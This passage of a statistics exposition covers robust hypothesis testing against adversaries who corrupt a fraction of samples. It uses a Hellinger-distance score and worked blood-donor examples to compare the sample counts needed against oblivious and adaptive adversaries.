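h(x) = (√p(x) − √p′(x)) / (√p(x) + √p′(x)),

which lies between −1 and 1. The average score under p exceeds the average under p′ by exactly 2H², where H is the Hellinger distance. An adversary who changes a fraction η of the records can move the sample's average score by at most 2η, even after seeing all of them. If η is at most H²/4, about 160/H² records are therefore enough to keep each kind of mistake below 1 in 20. For the two towns with shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), that is about 20,400 donors, with up to 0.19% of the records corrupt.

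In the Gaussian problem, the tester doesn't know which direction the mean might lie in and has to search for it in the data, so the adversary can exploit how the records align with one another. Here each record's score is fixed in advance, and the adversary can only choose which scores to change.

Near a threshold, even a slight rescaling of η can greatly increase the number of samples needed. In the earlier example, 2 in 10,000 donors in the first town have a rare blood type, and nobody in the second town does. A sample of 115,000 donors was enough against an oblivious adversary that removes 1.8 records in 10,000. A clean sample of that size from the first town contains 23 carriers on average, and an adaptive adversary with the same budget can delete 20. About 31% of samples contain at most 20 carriers, so the adversary can delete them all. To reduce that probability to 10%, the tester needs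 more than 800,000 donors, about seven times as many.
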